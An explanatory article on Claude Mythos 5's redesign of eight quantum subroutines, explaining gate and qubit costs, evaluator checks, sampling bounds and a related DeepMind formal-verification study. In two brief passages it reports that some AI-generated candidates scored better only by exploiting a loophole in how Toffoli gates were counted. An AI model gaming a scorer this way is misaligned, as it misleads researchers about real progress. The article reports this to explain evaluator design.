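# The eight quantum circuits redesigned by Claude Mythos 5 in the October 2026 Anthropic, Harvard and QuEra study

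## What the study compared and how the cost of a quantum circuit is counted

A quantum circuit is a fixed sequence of elementary operations, or gates, on the qubits of a quantum computer. Large quantum algorithms spend much of their effort on a few such circuits, which they run repeatedly as subroutines. In October 2026 Andi Gu, Alek Kemeny, Susanne Yelin and Mikhail Lukin published new designs for eight of these subroutines. Claude Mythos 5, a large language model from Anthropic, proposed the designs, and a separate program checked and scored them. Gu, Kemeny and colleagues (2026) report in *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* that seven of the eight need both fewer qubits and fewer Toffoli gates (a resource-intensive kind of gate) than the best earlier designs. The eighth, for adding points on an elliptic curve, offers a new trade-off between the two.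 According to Anthropic's *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026), Gu led the work in the company's STEM Fellows Program, mentored by Kemeny, a quantum physicist at Anthropic. Yelin is at Harvard, and Lukin is at Harvard and QuEra Computing, a maker of quantum computers.

### Qubits and logical qubits

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a qubit can also be in a superposition, a combination of 0 and 1 in which each value has a number called its amplitude. Three qubits can hold a combination of all eight strings from 000 to 111, and a gate acts on every string in the combination. Reading the qubits gives only one string at random, and the probability of getting a given string is the square of its amplitude's size. A useful algorithm therefore has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel before the qubits are read.

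Existing quantum computers have hundreds to thousands of qubits, which Anthropic calls too few for many of the algorithms that promise a practical advantage. Small disturbances easily corrupt qubits, so designers of large algorithms assume error correction, which spreads the state of one logical qubit over many physical ones. The qubit counts for the eight circuits refer to logical qubits.

### Why ordinary code does not carry over

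Most of the eight subroutines perform computations that are easy for a laptop. These computations are harder on a quantum computer because it has to run them on inputs in superposition, which rules out two common practices in ordinary programming.

One is branching. Suppose a program adds 3 to a number if it is odd and 8 if it is even. An ordinary processor checks the number and performs only the addition it needs. If the number is in a superposition of odd and even values, checking it would destroy the superposition, so the circuit has to contain both additions, each controlled by the qubit that distinguishes odd from even. As Gu and colleagues point out, every branch then adds to the cost, even one that applies to only a few inputs. Likewise, a loop that usually finishes in 10 rounds but sometimes needs 50 must run for 50 rounds every time. If the task tolerates a small rate of wrong answers,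 the designer can leave out parts of the circuit that only rare inputs need.

The other habit is overwriting. Ordinary code routinely discards intermediate values, but quantum gates are reversible, meaning that their output always determines their input. The logical AND of two bits isn't reversible, because an output of 0 could have come from 00, 01 or 10. The Toffoli gate makes it reversible by keeping both inputs and flipping a third bit if they are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up holding the AND. *Simulating classical computations*, from IBM's course material, shows how to rebuild any circuit of ordinary logic gates from Toffoli gates, NOT gates and controlled-NOT gates, which flip one bit if another is 1. The conversion is mechanical, but it leaves an intermediate value behind at nearly every step.

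### Clearing a scratch qubit

A small textbook-style example shows what has to happen to those leftovers. The circuit should flip a target qubit *t* if three qubits *a*, *b* and *c* are all 1. A Toffoli gate flips its target based on only two other qubits, so the circuit needs a scratch qubit *s*, which starts at 0.

1. A Toffoli gate on *a* and *b* writes their AND to *s*.
2. A Toffoli gate on *s* and *c* flips *t* if both are 1.
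3. A second Toffoli gate on *a* and *b* flips *s* under the same condition as in step 1.

Since *a* and *b* have not changed since step 1, step 3 undoes that step and returns *s* to 0 for any inputs. Resetting *s* this way is called uncomputation. When all three inputs are 1, *s* goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0, while *t* stays flipped. The circuit uses three Toffoli gates and five qubits.

Step 3 would serve no purpose on an ordinary computer, but skipping it on a quantum computer can spoil later operations on *a*. For example, if *a* is in an equal superposition of 0 and 1, with *b* at 1 and *c* at 0, then *t* never changes. A common gate, the Hadamard, turns such a superposition back into a definite 0, because the two contributions to the outcome 1 have opposite signs and cancel. If step 3 has run, *a* therefore comes out as 0 every time. If it has not, *s* holds a copy of *a*, so one contribution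 to the outcome 1 comes with *s* at 0 and the other with *s* at 1. These contributions belong to different strings and cannot cancel, so *a* comes out as 0 or 1 with equal probability. Physicists say that *a* and *s* are entangled. The target qubit is correct in both cases, so a test that checked only that qubit would miss the fault.

A standard shortcut can clear the scratch qubit without a Toffoli, by measuring it in a suitable way and repairing the side effects with simpler gates. *Halving the cost of QROM again via dense encoding* (2026), which deals with circuits that look up entries in a table of ordinary data, therefore counts one Toffoli for each AND and none for clearing it. By that rule, the circuit above uses two Toffolis instead of three. A comparison between two designs is fair only if both are counted by the same rule.

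### Why Toffoli gates and qubits are what people count

In practical error-correcting codes such as the surface code, the most studied one, Toffoli gates and the related T gates take significantly more time than any other gate and tie up a very large number of physical qubits, as Lee, Berry and colleagues (2020) explain in *Even more efficient quantum computations of chemistry through tensor hypercontraction*. The machine cannot efficiently apply these gates directly to protected data, so it prepares a special state in a separate area, called a "factory", and uses up that state to perform the gate.

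Gidney and Fowler's *Efficient magic state factories with a catalyzed CCZ to 2T transformation* describes a factory with a footprint of 12*d* by 6*d* that delivers one state for a Toffoli gate every 5.5*d* cycles of error correction. Here *d* is the code distance, a measure of how strongly the code protects its data. Doubling *d* makes this factory four times as large and half as fast. A NOT or a controlled-NOT takes little space and time by comparison, and most resource estimates leave those gates out.

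The qubit count is the largest number of logical qubits that the circuit uses at any one time. A machine with fewer logical qubits than this cannot run the circuit, no matter how much time is available.

A designer can often lower one count by raising the other. In the example above, suppose a later part of the circuit needs the AND of *a* and *b* again. Leaving *s* uncleared keeps one more qubit occupied until then, while clearing and recomputing it frees the qubit but adds gates. In a circuit with thousands of intermediate values, this becomes a hard scheduling problem. *Reqomp* (2024), a method from ETH Zurich, automates it by generating versions of a given circuit with different balances of qubits and gates. The reduction can be large. *Trading T gates for dirty qubits in state preparation and unitary synthesis* uses extra qubits to reduce the number of T gates, at best quadratically,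 compared with earlier methods that use no extra qubits.

Published records often trade off gates and qubits differently. For a standard model of interacting electrons on a 20 by 20 grid, *Compiling the 2D Fermi-Hubbard ground-state energy estimation algorithm* (2026) gives a Toffoli count 3.37 times lower than an earlier estimate by Campbell, but Campbell's circuit needs fewer logical qubits. Which is better depends on how gates are weighed against qubits. Seven of the eight redesigned circuits are easier to judge because they reduce both counts, which is an improvement under any weighting.

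### Combined cost

To compare many candidate circuits, Gu and colleagues used a single number, the Toffoli count multiplied by the peak number of qubits in use, according to 林 (2026), *Claude提出新量子電路，如何省下計算過程的「草稿」？*, a Taiwanese news report that dates the preprint to October 15. This product is the combined cost, and lower is better. In an invented example, an old design needs 1,000 Toffoli gates on 100 qubits and a new one needs 250 on 80. The combined costs are 100,000 and 20,000, a fivefold gain, with a factor of 4 from the gates and a factor of 1.25 from the qubits.

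The product roughly measures how many qubits a calculation uses and for how long. A circuit with 1,000 gates on 100 qubits scores the same as one with 100 gates on 1,000 qubits, but a machine with 500 logical qubits can run only the first.

A subroutine's score may also overstate the gain for the full algorithm. Suppose the algorithm around the invented circuits keeps 900 other qubits occupied while the subroutine runs. Replacing 1,000 gates on 1,000 qubits with 250 gates on 980 is about a fourfold gain for this stretch of the calculation, and almost none of it comes from using fewer qubits. The qubit saving would matter again if the subroutine were the part that pushed the algorithm over the available machine's limit. According to 林, the preprint includes the caveat that the right score depends on the hardware and the application.

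### FeMoco and the value of better design

FeMoco is the best-documented example of how much difference circuit design can make. It is a cluster of iron, molybdenum, sulfur and carbon atoms at the active site of nitrogenase, the enzyme that lets some microbes take nitrogen from the air. *Faster quantum chemistry simulations on a quantum computer with improved tensor factorization* (2025) explains that FeMoco became a common benchmark for quantum computing because conventional methods of calculation fail on the interactions between its electrons. The task is to estimate the molecule's lowest energy to a fixed accuracy.

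*Fast quantum simulation of electronic structure by spectrum amplification* (Low, King and colleagues, 2025) collects the successive estimates for the smaller of two standard models of the molecule. The last column of the table below is the product of each estimate's two counts.

| Year | Main change | Qubits | Toffoli gates | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | First estimate | 111 | 50 trillion | 5.6 × 10¹⁵ |
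| 2019 | Single factorization | 3,320 | 95 billion | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 2020 | Double factorization | 3,600 | 23 billion | 8.3 × 10¹³ |
| 2020 | Tensor hypercontraction | 2,142 | 5.3 billion | 1.1 × 10¹³ |
| 2024 | Double factorization with symmetry compression | 1,994 | 2.6 billion | 5.2 × 10¹² |
| 2025 | Spectrum amplification with a new factorization | 1,137 | 341 million | 3.9 × 10¹¹ |

The Toffoli count fell by a factor of nearly 150,000 in eight years, with no change in the molecule or the hardware. (The same paper's introduction gives the drop as seven orders of magnitude, but its table shows a little over five.) Combined cost fell less, by a factor of about 14,000, because the 2017 circuit, though slow, used very few qubits. From 2017 to 2019 the Toffoli count fell more than 500-fold but the number of qubits rose 30-fold, so combined cost fell only about 18-fold. After 2020 both counts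 fell.

Lee and colleagues calculated that just preparing the special states for the 2017 version would occupy a million physical qubits for four decades.

Most of these gains came from rethinking the mathematics. The factorizations describe the repulsion between electrons compactly, so the circuit has less data to load and process. Spectrum amplification takes the energy relative to a point just below its lowest value and works with a kind of square root of it. The square root of a small number is much larger than the number, so a cruder measurement is enough. If the energy above that point is 0.0001, measuring it to within 10% requires a tolerance of 0.00001. Its square root is 0.01, and measuring that to within about 5%, or 0.0005, gives the energy just as precisely with a tolerance 50 times looser. With a looser tolerance, the core circuit has to be repeated fewer times.

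The total cost in this method is essentially the number of repetitions multiplied by the cost of one pass through the core circuit. Spectrum amplification mainly reduces the number of repetitions. A better subroutine reduces the cost of each pass, and a gate saved in one pass is saved in every repetition. Work of this kind supports Kohli's claim, in *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (2026), that the timeline for useful quantum computing depends on algorithms as much as on hardware.

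### What logical counts leave out

FeMoco also shows that a machine needs many more physical qubits than the logical count. Lee and colleagues estimated that their 2020 design, with 2,142 logical qubits, would need about four million physical qubits and take just under four days to run, assuming a microsecond per error-correction cycle and an error rate of 0.1% per gate. That is nearly 1,900 physical qubits for each logical one, including the factories and the space for moving data.

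The ratio varies with the hardware and the layout. *A Denser Planar Surface Code* (2026) fits the same molecule onto 89,000 physical qubits by packing them more tightly. The runtime is then about a month, but it drops very quickly with slightly more qubits. The smallest product of qubits and runtime in that paper is 1.3 million qubit-hours. *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits* (2026) uses the same parameters to represent the molecule but assumes different hardware, superconducting qubits designed to suppress one of the two main types of error. Its estimate is 6,808 qubits for 23.6 hours, or about 160,000 qubit-hours. Hardware and layout can therefore produce an eightfold difference with the chemistry held fixed. Both are paper designs, however, and a cat qubit may be harder to build than an ordinary one.

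Even at the logical level, a Toffoli count leaves out some of what a circuit needs. A circuit might save Toffoli gates by adding many easier ones, or it might force the machine to wait for measurement results. *Halving the cost of QROM again via dense encoding* leaves the scheduling of easier gates, measurement delays and physical layout to future work, and says that these will determine how much its savings help on a particular machine. In the Fermi-Hubbard work mentioned above, the preferred measure is active volume, though Toffoli counts are also reported because they remain the convention. According to that work, a lower Toffoli count also lowers the active volume, provided the number of easier gates does not grow much. A lower Toffoli count therefore usually means that a circuit needs fewer resources overall, but a tenfold reduction need not make a machine ten times smaller or faster.

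### The eight tasks

Gu and colleagues drew their tasks from numerical computation, chemistry, optimization, quantum simulation and number theory. Each circuit evaluates an ordinary function on inputs in superposition.

Two of the tasks are numerical functions. The HHL rotation, part of Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd's algorithm for systems of linear equations, turns a qubit by an angle that depends on a number held in other qubits. The Gaussian task evaluates the bell curve. Another task is a decoder for decoded quantum interferometry (DQI), an algorithm that turns certain optimization problems into the problem of correcting errors in a message. Antipov (2026), in the Russian press report *53 часа на задачу, над которой ученые бились годами*, identifies it as a decoder for Reed–Solomon codes, a family of error-correcting codes long used in data storage.

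Elliptic-curve point addition comes from number theory and is a building block of the quantum attack on part of today's cryptography. The other four tasks come from the same range of fields. Each redesigned circuit is compared with a baseline, an earlier design for the same task. Point addition has several baselines, some with fewer gates and some with fewer qubits, and 林 notes that the task's documentation does not single one out.

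## How the designs were produced and checked

Automatic tools for simplifying quantum circuits usually replace a short run of gates with an equivalent one, for example by deleting two identical Toffoli gates in a row, which cancel out. Each replacement preserves what the circuit does, but Gu and colleagues point out that this method limits the search to variations on one design. They instead let a language model write any circuit, and a separate program, the evaluator, rejects the incorrect ones.

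### The search

Each search started from a plain-language description of the task. According to 林, Claude Mythos 5 proposed circuits by writing Python code. The evaluator checked each circuit, counted its Toffoli gates and qubits, and returned any errors along with a score that combined the two counts. The model then revised the design or tried another. Each search followed several approaches at once and kept useful candidates for later rounds.

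Researchers call a search of this kind evolutionary because it alternates between variation and selection. *AI-Driven Evolutionary Approach for Autonomous Quantum Algorithm Discovery*, a conference abstract, describes the same cycle in OpenEvolve, an open-source version of Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system. Older evolutionary algorithms make small random changes, most of which break the program. A language model can instead read the error message and the score, work out what went wrong, and replace the whole algorithm if necessary.

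A November 2026 study of circuits for pricing financial contracts, *Reducing the arithmetic cost of quantum derivative pricing with language-model circuit design*, adopted the same organization partway through. In one run, the agent started from a blank candidate and wrote the circuit, a program to fit its parameters and an emulator to test it. The resulting circuit uses 13,661 Toffoli gates and 524 qubits, and the product of the two numbers is about 7.2 million. Another task took one session for ideas, four for designs and two for rewrites. These seven sessions produced six programs, which the study describes as refinements of one lineage and not independent replications. Several good circuits from one search are therefore weaker evidence than the same number from separate searches.

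The pricing study also included a control without a language model, in which ordinary software filled in a fixed template with six sets of parameters. This helps show how much of a gain comes from the model's ideas and how much from adjusting numbers in a known design.

### What people did

The researchers chose the eight tasks and gave the model the descriptions and the evaluator. Antipov reports that nobody intervened during the ordinary cycles, but the researchers sometimes asked the model to widen its search. 林 mentions a similar request during the 53-hour run on elliptic-curve point addition. These requests suggest that the search could settle too early on one family of designs. This account fits Anthropic's description of Claude as "working largely on its own", at least for the circuits themselves.

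The evaluator is a larger human contribution than the occasional prompt, because the search improves only what the evaluator measures. An error in the evaluator can also do more damage than an error in a candidate, because it can steer the search toward circuits that score better only because of the error. This can happen if the evaluator misses a type of fault or miscounts a type of gate. In a Google DeepMind study, some candidates scored better because of how the rules counted Toffoli gates, without any improvement to the circuit.

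Crichigno and Flammia (2026), in *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents*, guarded against this by validating each evaluator and then freezing it before any agent submitted a solution. Their agents were also built on Claude models but worked on different problems, such as arranging a circuit on a chip where only neighboring qubits can interact. In the study by Gu and colleagues, the evaluator is "independent" in that it is a separate program from the model. It is still the team's own tool, and "OK" in the released files means the circuit passed the team's rules.

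Outsiders can inspect those rules because the team released the task descriptions, reference functions, candidate circuits, test programs and a log of results. 林 notes that someone who knows Python and some quantum computing could rerun the tests for a single task on an ordinary computer. Repeating the search would be more expensive because it requires many calls to a language model.

### What the evaluator checks

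For point addition, a test fails if the circuit gives the wrong answer, leaves a scratch qubit uncleared or produces the wrong phase. The first two faults appeared in the three-qubit example above. In these circuits, phase means the sign of an amplitude.

Suppose a circuit computes the right answer and leaves the scratch qubits clean for every input, but also flips the sign of the amplitude whenever input qubit *a* is 1. On a definite input, no measurement would reveal the flip, because probabilities depend only on an amplitude's size. But if *a* is in an equal superposition, the flipped sign reverses which contributions cancel at the Hadamard gate, and *a* comes out as 1 every time instead of 0. This error would ruin the algorithm that uses the circuit.

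Sign flips are a normal side effect of clearing scratch qubits by measurement. The measurement gives 0 or 1 at random, and a result of 1 flips the sign of every string in which the scratch qubit held a 1. The circuit then has to flip those signs back. This shortcut saves Toffoli gates, but a designer can easily get the repair wrong, so an evaluator that rewards low Toffoli counts needs a phase check.

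### Why an ordinary computer can run the tests

Simulating a quantum circuit generally requires tracking an amplitude for every bit string its qubits can hold. For 50 qubits, that is about 10¹⁵ amplitudes, and each additional qubit doubles the number. Gu and colleagues say this makes general quantum circuits hard to redesign, because directly testing a new design can require either a simulation whose computation grows exponentially with the number of qubits or a large working quantum computer.

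The circuits in the eight tasks are easier to test because they evaluate ordinary functions. A NOT, controlled-NOT or Toffoli gate turns each bit string into one bit string, and the gates that repair signs leave the string unchanged. When a circuit made of these gates starts on a single string, the evaluator therefore only has to store the current bits and one sign. If the circuit clears a scratch qubit by measurement, a simulator can pick the result at random and update the sign.

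One of the new point-addition circuits uses up to 935 qubits at once. Its full quantum state could have 2⁹³⁵ amplitudes, far more than any computer could store, but simulating the circuit on one input requires storing only 935 bits and a sign, or less than 120 bytes. The circuit has about four million Toffoli gates, so 100,000 tests involve roughly 400 billion Toffoli operations on bits, which an ordinary computer can manage.

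The tests use definite inputs, while a quantum algorithm will run the circuit on superpositions. Quantum gates are linear, so their effect on a superposition is the sum of their effects on the individual strings. A circuit that produces the right string with the right sign and clean scratch qubits for every definite input is therefore also right for every superposition of inputs.

The method does not work for most complete quantum algorithms. These use gates such as the Hadamard to split strings and recombine them, and the number of strings soon becomes too large to track. The evaluator can therefore check a decoder or a point addition, but not the whole algorithm that uses it.

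### What random tests can establish

A circuit with a 256-bit input has about 10⁷⁷ possible inputs, so no computer can try them all. For large input ranges the evaluator tests a random sample instead.

A circuit that fails on a fraction *p* of its inputs passes one random test with probability 1 − *p*. It passes 100,000 independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is close to *e*⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ᵖ for small *p*. The table shows this probability for several failure rates.

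| True failure rate | Average failures in 100,000 tests | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 3 in 100,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 90% |

Zero failures in 100,000 tests is good evidence that a circuit's true failure rate is below about 3 in 100,000, or 1 in 33,000, because a circuit with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. This bound does not depend on the number of possible inputs, so sampling is useful even when that number is enormous. But sampling cannot show that a circuit is always right. A circuit that is wrong on 10⁷⁰ of its 10⁷⁷ inputs would pass all 100,000 tests about 99% of the time.

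According to 林, the rules for point addition allow up to 20 failures in 100,000 tests, or 0.02%. A circuit whose true failure rate is somewhat higher can still pass. A circuit with a true rate of 0.01% almost always passes, one at 0.02% passes slightly more than half the time, and one at 0.03% passes about 3.5% of the time.

Those odds apply to a single circuit, but a search may involve testing many. If 20 candidates each had a true rate of 0.03%, the chance that at least one passed would be about even. The usual remedy is to test the final design again on inputs that weren't used in the search. The pricing study includes such a test for one of its contracts, using a million simulated price paths under a preregistered plan.

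Sampling also measures failures on typical inputs, so the circuit may fail more often in use than in the tests if the surrounding algorithm gives most of its weight to unusual inputs. Failures also add up over repeated calls. If a subroutine fails 0.02% of the time and the failures are unrelated, an algorithm that calls it 100 times has roughly a 2% chance of at least one failure. That may be acceptable if the algorithm's final answer is easy to check and the computation can be run again.

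### What a failure allowance saves

The new point-addition circuit runs the main loop of its arithmetic for 533 rounds. Some rare inputs need more and come out wrong, but they fit within the failure allowance. A proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, puts the worst case at 590 rounds, so a loop long enough for every input would be about 11% longer. (The proof covers the mathematics of the method, but not the complete circuit or its gate count.)

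Allowing a small failure rate can save much more than that. After 403 million simulations, the model set aside 19 qubits in the decoder for an intermediate value that would need hundreds in the worst case. Antipov puts the resulting failure rate at about 1 in 10,000, which is within the task's limit.

These savings matter for the comparison with earlier designs. If a baseline has to be right on every input and the new circuit does not, part of the gain comes from an easier task. Neither Antipov nor 林 reports whether the baselines had the same allowances. For point addition, an 11% longer loop would make little difference to a severalfold gain. The allowance matters more for the decoder, where it saves hundreds of qubits, and a baseline redesigned under the same rule might also become smaller. The released task files state the permitted failure rates, so readers can compare them with each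 baseline's assumptions.

### Proofs instead of samples

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced a different approach to checking in *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026). Its system uses teams of AI agents, running on Google's language model Gemini 4, to write quantum programs and prove them correct in Lean.

People first write a formal specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. An agent then supplies a program, with proofs that it meets the specification and uses no more resources than stated. Lean checks every step of the proofs. A valid proof applies to every input the specification covers, so there is no sampling error, and it does not require running the program.

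This makes it possible to check programs that no ordinary computer could simulate. One task simulates a molecule for a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second, and treats all 187 electrons and 47 nuclei as quantum particles. Representing them alone takes 5,616 qubits, and the program's error must stay within a set limit for every possible starting state. Kohli and colleagues conclude that testing supplemented by a proof works well for circuits such as arithmetic, but that general algorithms on hundreds or thousands of qubits need formal proof.

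A proof can be valid even when the specification is flawed. Candidates that used the loophole in the counting of Toffoli gates met the specification as written, so the researchers and agent teams had to revise it. An external verifier and criticism from other teams caught other flawed candidates, which had broken proofs or relied on inaccurate resource estimates.

Specifications can also be stricter than the application needs. To match its baseline, the molecular simulation has to be correct even for starting states that never occur in nature because they violate the symmetry rules electrons obey. A looser specification might allow a circuit that uses fewer resources, much as a failure allowance does.

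The search was more collaborative than the one Gu and colleagues described. Agent teams shared proved results through a wiki and discussed unproved ideas at organized conferences. In the molecular simulation, the record passed from one team to another eight times after the first team's initial run. The largest single improvement, a 34% cut in the resources required, began as one team's conference proposal, which another team refined and proved. A note proving that one shortcut could not work also stopped two proposals by other teams. Across the three scientific applications, once the wiki and conferences were both running, ideas from within a team accounted for an average of 61% of the reduction in resources, ideas from conferences for 24% and ideas from the wiki for 15%. These shares are approximate because a single proof often combines ideas from several places.

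One improvement is in the program for the molecule, which has to give each nucleus a weight in proportion to its electric charge. Preparing unequal weights takes a lot of computation. The new version treats a nucleus of charge 6 as six unit charges at the same point. It prepares equal weights for all the unit charges, which takes less computation, and uses ordinary logic to assign six of them to that nucleus.

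Kohli and colleagues report the following gains over their baselines.

| Task | What the cost measures | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Search with several quantum processors in parallel | Expected rounds of queries | Up to 2.57-fold |
| Arcsine function | Qubits × T gates | 290-fold |
| Slowing of charged particles in fusion fuel | Qubits × T gates | 11.8-fold |
| Molecule driven by light | Qubits × T gates | 8.22-fold |
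| Cytochrome P450, an enzyme that breaks down drugs | Qubits × T gates | 2.49-fold |

These figures do not show whether the DeepMind system is better or worse at design than Claude Mythos 5, because the tasks are different and three of the five are complete simulations. A much better subroutine may have only a modest effect on a complete simulation's total, so a 2.49-fold gain there could be harder to achieve than a larger gain on an isolated function.

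The resource counts also use different units. A common construction makes one Toffoli gate from four T gates. This factor of four cancels out of a ratio between two circuits if all their T gates come from Toffoli gates, but some circuits also use T gates for other operations, such as rotations.

The choice of baseline can affect the reported improvement as much as the design does. For cytochrome P450, the best published cost was 2.26 trillion. Kohli and colleagues first lowered it to account for recent improvements by others, then adjusted it to 1.09 trillion because their task covers several energy levels and the published one covers only the lowest. The new circuit's cost is 437 billion, which is a 2.5-fold improvement over the adjusted baseline and a 5.2-fold improvement over the original published figure.

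## Two numerical functions: the HHL rotation and the Gaussian

The choice of baseline also affects how impressive the gains are for the two numerical functions whose circuits Claude Mythos 5 redesigned. Press reports put the reductions in combined resource use at about 32-fold for the HHL rotation and 39-fold for the Gaussian. Both fit Anthropic's description of some of the eight gains as "an order of magnitude or more". An ordinary computer evaluates either function in nanoseconds. Published quantum versions differ in age, precision and the range of inputs they accept, so the size of the gain depends on which version is used for comparison.

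### The HHL rotation

Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd's 2009 algorithm solves systems of linear equations, written *Ax* = *b*, where *A* is a known table of coefficients (a matrix), *b* is a known list of numbers and *x* is the unknown list. The algorithm stores the lists in amplitudes, so 20 qubits can hold about a million numbers. Reading out every entry of the solution would take a very large number of runs, so the algorithm is mainly useful for estimating some overall property of the solution.

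These matrices stretch certain directions, called eigenvectors, without turning them. Each eigenvector's stretching factor is its eigenvalue, λ. To solve the equations, the algorithm splits *b* into its parts along the eigenvectors and divides each part by the matching λ. This takes four steps.

1. It loads *b* into the amplitudes of one set of qubits.
2. A procedure called phase estimation writes the eigenvalue for each eigenvector into a second set. Since *b* is usually a mixture of eigenvectors, these qubits hold a superposition of eigenvalues.
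3. The circuit rotates one extra qubit so that its amplitude for 1 becomes *C*/λ, where *C* is a constant no larger than the smallest eigenvalue.
4. The algorithm uncomputes the eigenvalues and measures the extra qubit. If the result is 1, the remaining amplitudes are proportional to the solution. If it is 0, the run has failed.

Step 3 is the HHL rotation, which the algorithm needs because gates preserve total probability and so cannot directly divide each amplitude by a different number. The rotation moves the unwanted part of each amplitude to strings in which the extra qubit is 0, and the measurement then removes those strings.

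Suppose *b* has amplitudes 0.6 and 0.8 along two eigenvectors with eigenvalues 1 and 0.5. The solution then has components 0.6 and 1.6, a ratio of 3 to 8. With *C* = 0.5, the rotation multiplies the amplitudes by 0.5 and 1, which gives 0.3 and 0.8, the same ratio. The chance of measuring 1 is 0.3² + 0.8², or 73%.

In the convention used here, rotating a qubit from 0 through an angle θ gives it an amplitude of sin θ for 1, so the angle has to be arcsin(*C*/λ). In the example, the two angles are 30° and 90°. Once the circuit has the angle in binary, each bit can control a fixed rotation, such as 45° for the first bit and 22.5° for the next. Computing the angle is harder, because the circuit has to perform a division and an arcsine on a superposition of eigenvalues.

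*Optimizing Quantum Circuits for Arithmetic* (Häner, Roetteler and Svore, 2018) gives reversible circuits for both operations. It obtains 1/*a* from the inverse square root, 1/√*a*, which is computed by Newton's method, starting from a guess *y* and repeatedly replacing it with *y*(1.5 − *ay*²/2). For *a* = 2 and a first guess of 0.7, one round gives 0.707 and the next gives 0.7071068, which is correct to seven decimal places.

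Each round contains several multiplications, and the number of Toffoli gates in a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. A good first guess saves gates by reducing the number of rounds needed. Häner and colleagues adapted a trick from the computer game *Quake III Arena* that uses little computation to make a rough guess from the position of the leading 1 in the binary number. By tuning the constants in this guess, they saved one round, or 20–25% of the total.

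The arcsine is difficult because its slope becomes infinite at 1 and −1, where polynomials fit it badly. Häner and colleagues follow an ordinary mathematics library, Cephes, which uses a polynomial for inputs between −0.5 and 0.5. For larger inputs it uses an identity:

arcsin(*x*) = π/2 − 2 arcsin(√((1 − *x*)/2))

For *x* = 0.98, the number inside the square root is 0.01, so the polynomial's input is only 0.1. However, a quantum circuit has to include the square root for every input.

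A linear-equation solver can avoid this extra computation. Häner and colleagues point out that some applications can rescale the input so that it never exceeds 0.5, which removes the square root and makes the arcsine take about as much computation as a sine. In the example above, this means lowering *C* from 0.5 to 0.25. The chance of success then drops from 73% to about 18%, so the algorithm needs about four times as many attempts if it repeats failed runs. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much of each run the rotation takes up.

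A circuit built only for this rotation can also skip the separate division and arcsine, since it needs only their combined result. *Compilation of Fault-Tolerant Quantum Heuristics for Combinatorial Optimization* (2020) does something similar for an optimization algorithm, approximating the whole angle, arcsin(exp(−*z*/2)), with straight line segments. Because the slope diverges at *z* = 0, the segments meet at points that start at 1/2,048 and double each time, so the shortest segments lie where the curve is steepest. The error is about 0.03, which is adequate for that algorithm but coarse for solving equations.

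Small eigenvalues make high precision especially important in a linear-equation solver. An error of 0.0001 in the stored value of λ changes *C*/λ by about 10% when λ is 0.001, but by only 0.01% when λ is 1.

Gu and colleagues report that both the gate and qubit counts fell, and both reductions contribute to the 32-fold gain. If the new circuit used half as many qubits as its baseline, its Toffoli count would have to be 16 times lower. With a quarter as many, it would have to be 8 times lower.

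The closest published comparison suggests that the reduction in gates contributed more than the reduction in qubits. For the arcsine alone, Kohli and colleagues report a circuit with 3,698 T gates on 100 qubits. The product of these counts is about 370,000, compared with more than 108 million for a 2018 baseline, which is a 290-fold gain. Häner and colleagues tested circuits with up to several hundred qubits. If the baseline used 500, it would need about 216,000 T gates, and the gain would be a factor of 58 from gates and 5 from qubits. With 300 qubits, the factors would be about 97 and 3.

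In the same study, the agents first searched for a circuit for such a function using only gates that an ordinary computer can simulate on one input at a time, as in the evaluator for Claude's circuits. This let them check candidates by testing, and it reduced resource use to 4,152 T gates on 100 qubits, about 260 times below the baseline. They then moved to a wider set of gates that required formal proof. With these, they looked up the polynomial coefficients with 33% fewer gates, which reduced total resource use by another 11%.

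### The Gaussian

The Gaussian function exp(−*x*²) is the bell curve. It equals 1 at *x* = 0, about 0.37 at *x* = 1 and about 0.0001 at *x* = 3.

Chemists use the Gaussian to describe where electrons are likely to be in a molecule. They build each orbital, the wave that describes a single electron, from a sum of Gaussians centered on the atoms. A simulation needs many integrals over these orbitals. Some give the energy of one electron on its own, and others give the repulsion between two. Each repulsion integral involves four orbitals, so 100 orbitals give 100 million combinations before symmetry reduces the number.

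A quantum computer can load these integrals from a table or compute them as needed. To compute them, the circuit holds a superposition of points in space and evaluates the orbitals at each point. Häner and colleagues list Gaussians and the inverse square root as the functions this requires. The inverse square root is needed because repulsion depends on 1/*r*, and the circuit can easily compute *r*² from the coordinates.

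Other applications need numbers that follow a bell-shaped distribution, which is a different task. *Quantum Box-Muller Transform* (2026) adapts an old method that turns evenly distributed random numbers into normally distributed ones using a logarithm, a square root, a sine and a cosine, without evaluating exp(−*x*²).

Circuits for these functions usually work with fixed-point numbers, in which the binary point stays in the same place. With eight bits, two of them before the point, 01.101000 stands for 1 + 1/2 + 1/8, or 1.625. The smallest step is 1/64, and the circuit has to round any result that falls between steps. Each extra bit after the point halves the step.

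Ordinary computers mostly use floating-point numbers, whose point moves to suit the size of the value. In a quantum circuit, that size can differ between bit strings in the superposition, so the circuit would need controlled shifts for every possible position of the point. Fixed-point numbers avoid these shifts, but they need enough bits for both the largest and smallest values that matter.

The simplest way to evaluate a Gaussian is to store every answer in a table, but a 20-bit input would need about a million entries. Another way is to sum the power series 1 − *x*² + *x*⁴/2 − *x*⁶/6 + …. At *x* = 3, its terms grow to more than 1,000 before they cancel to leave about 0.0001, so the circuit would need many extra bits for the intermediate values.

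The usual compromise is to divide the curve into pieces and fit a polynomial to each. For an error of 0.00001, straight lines would require about 400 equal pieces on one side of the curve. Cubic polynomials need only about 15 pieces, but evaluating each cubic takes three multiplications instead of one.

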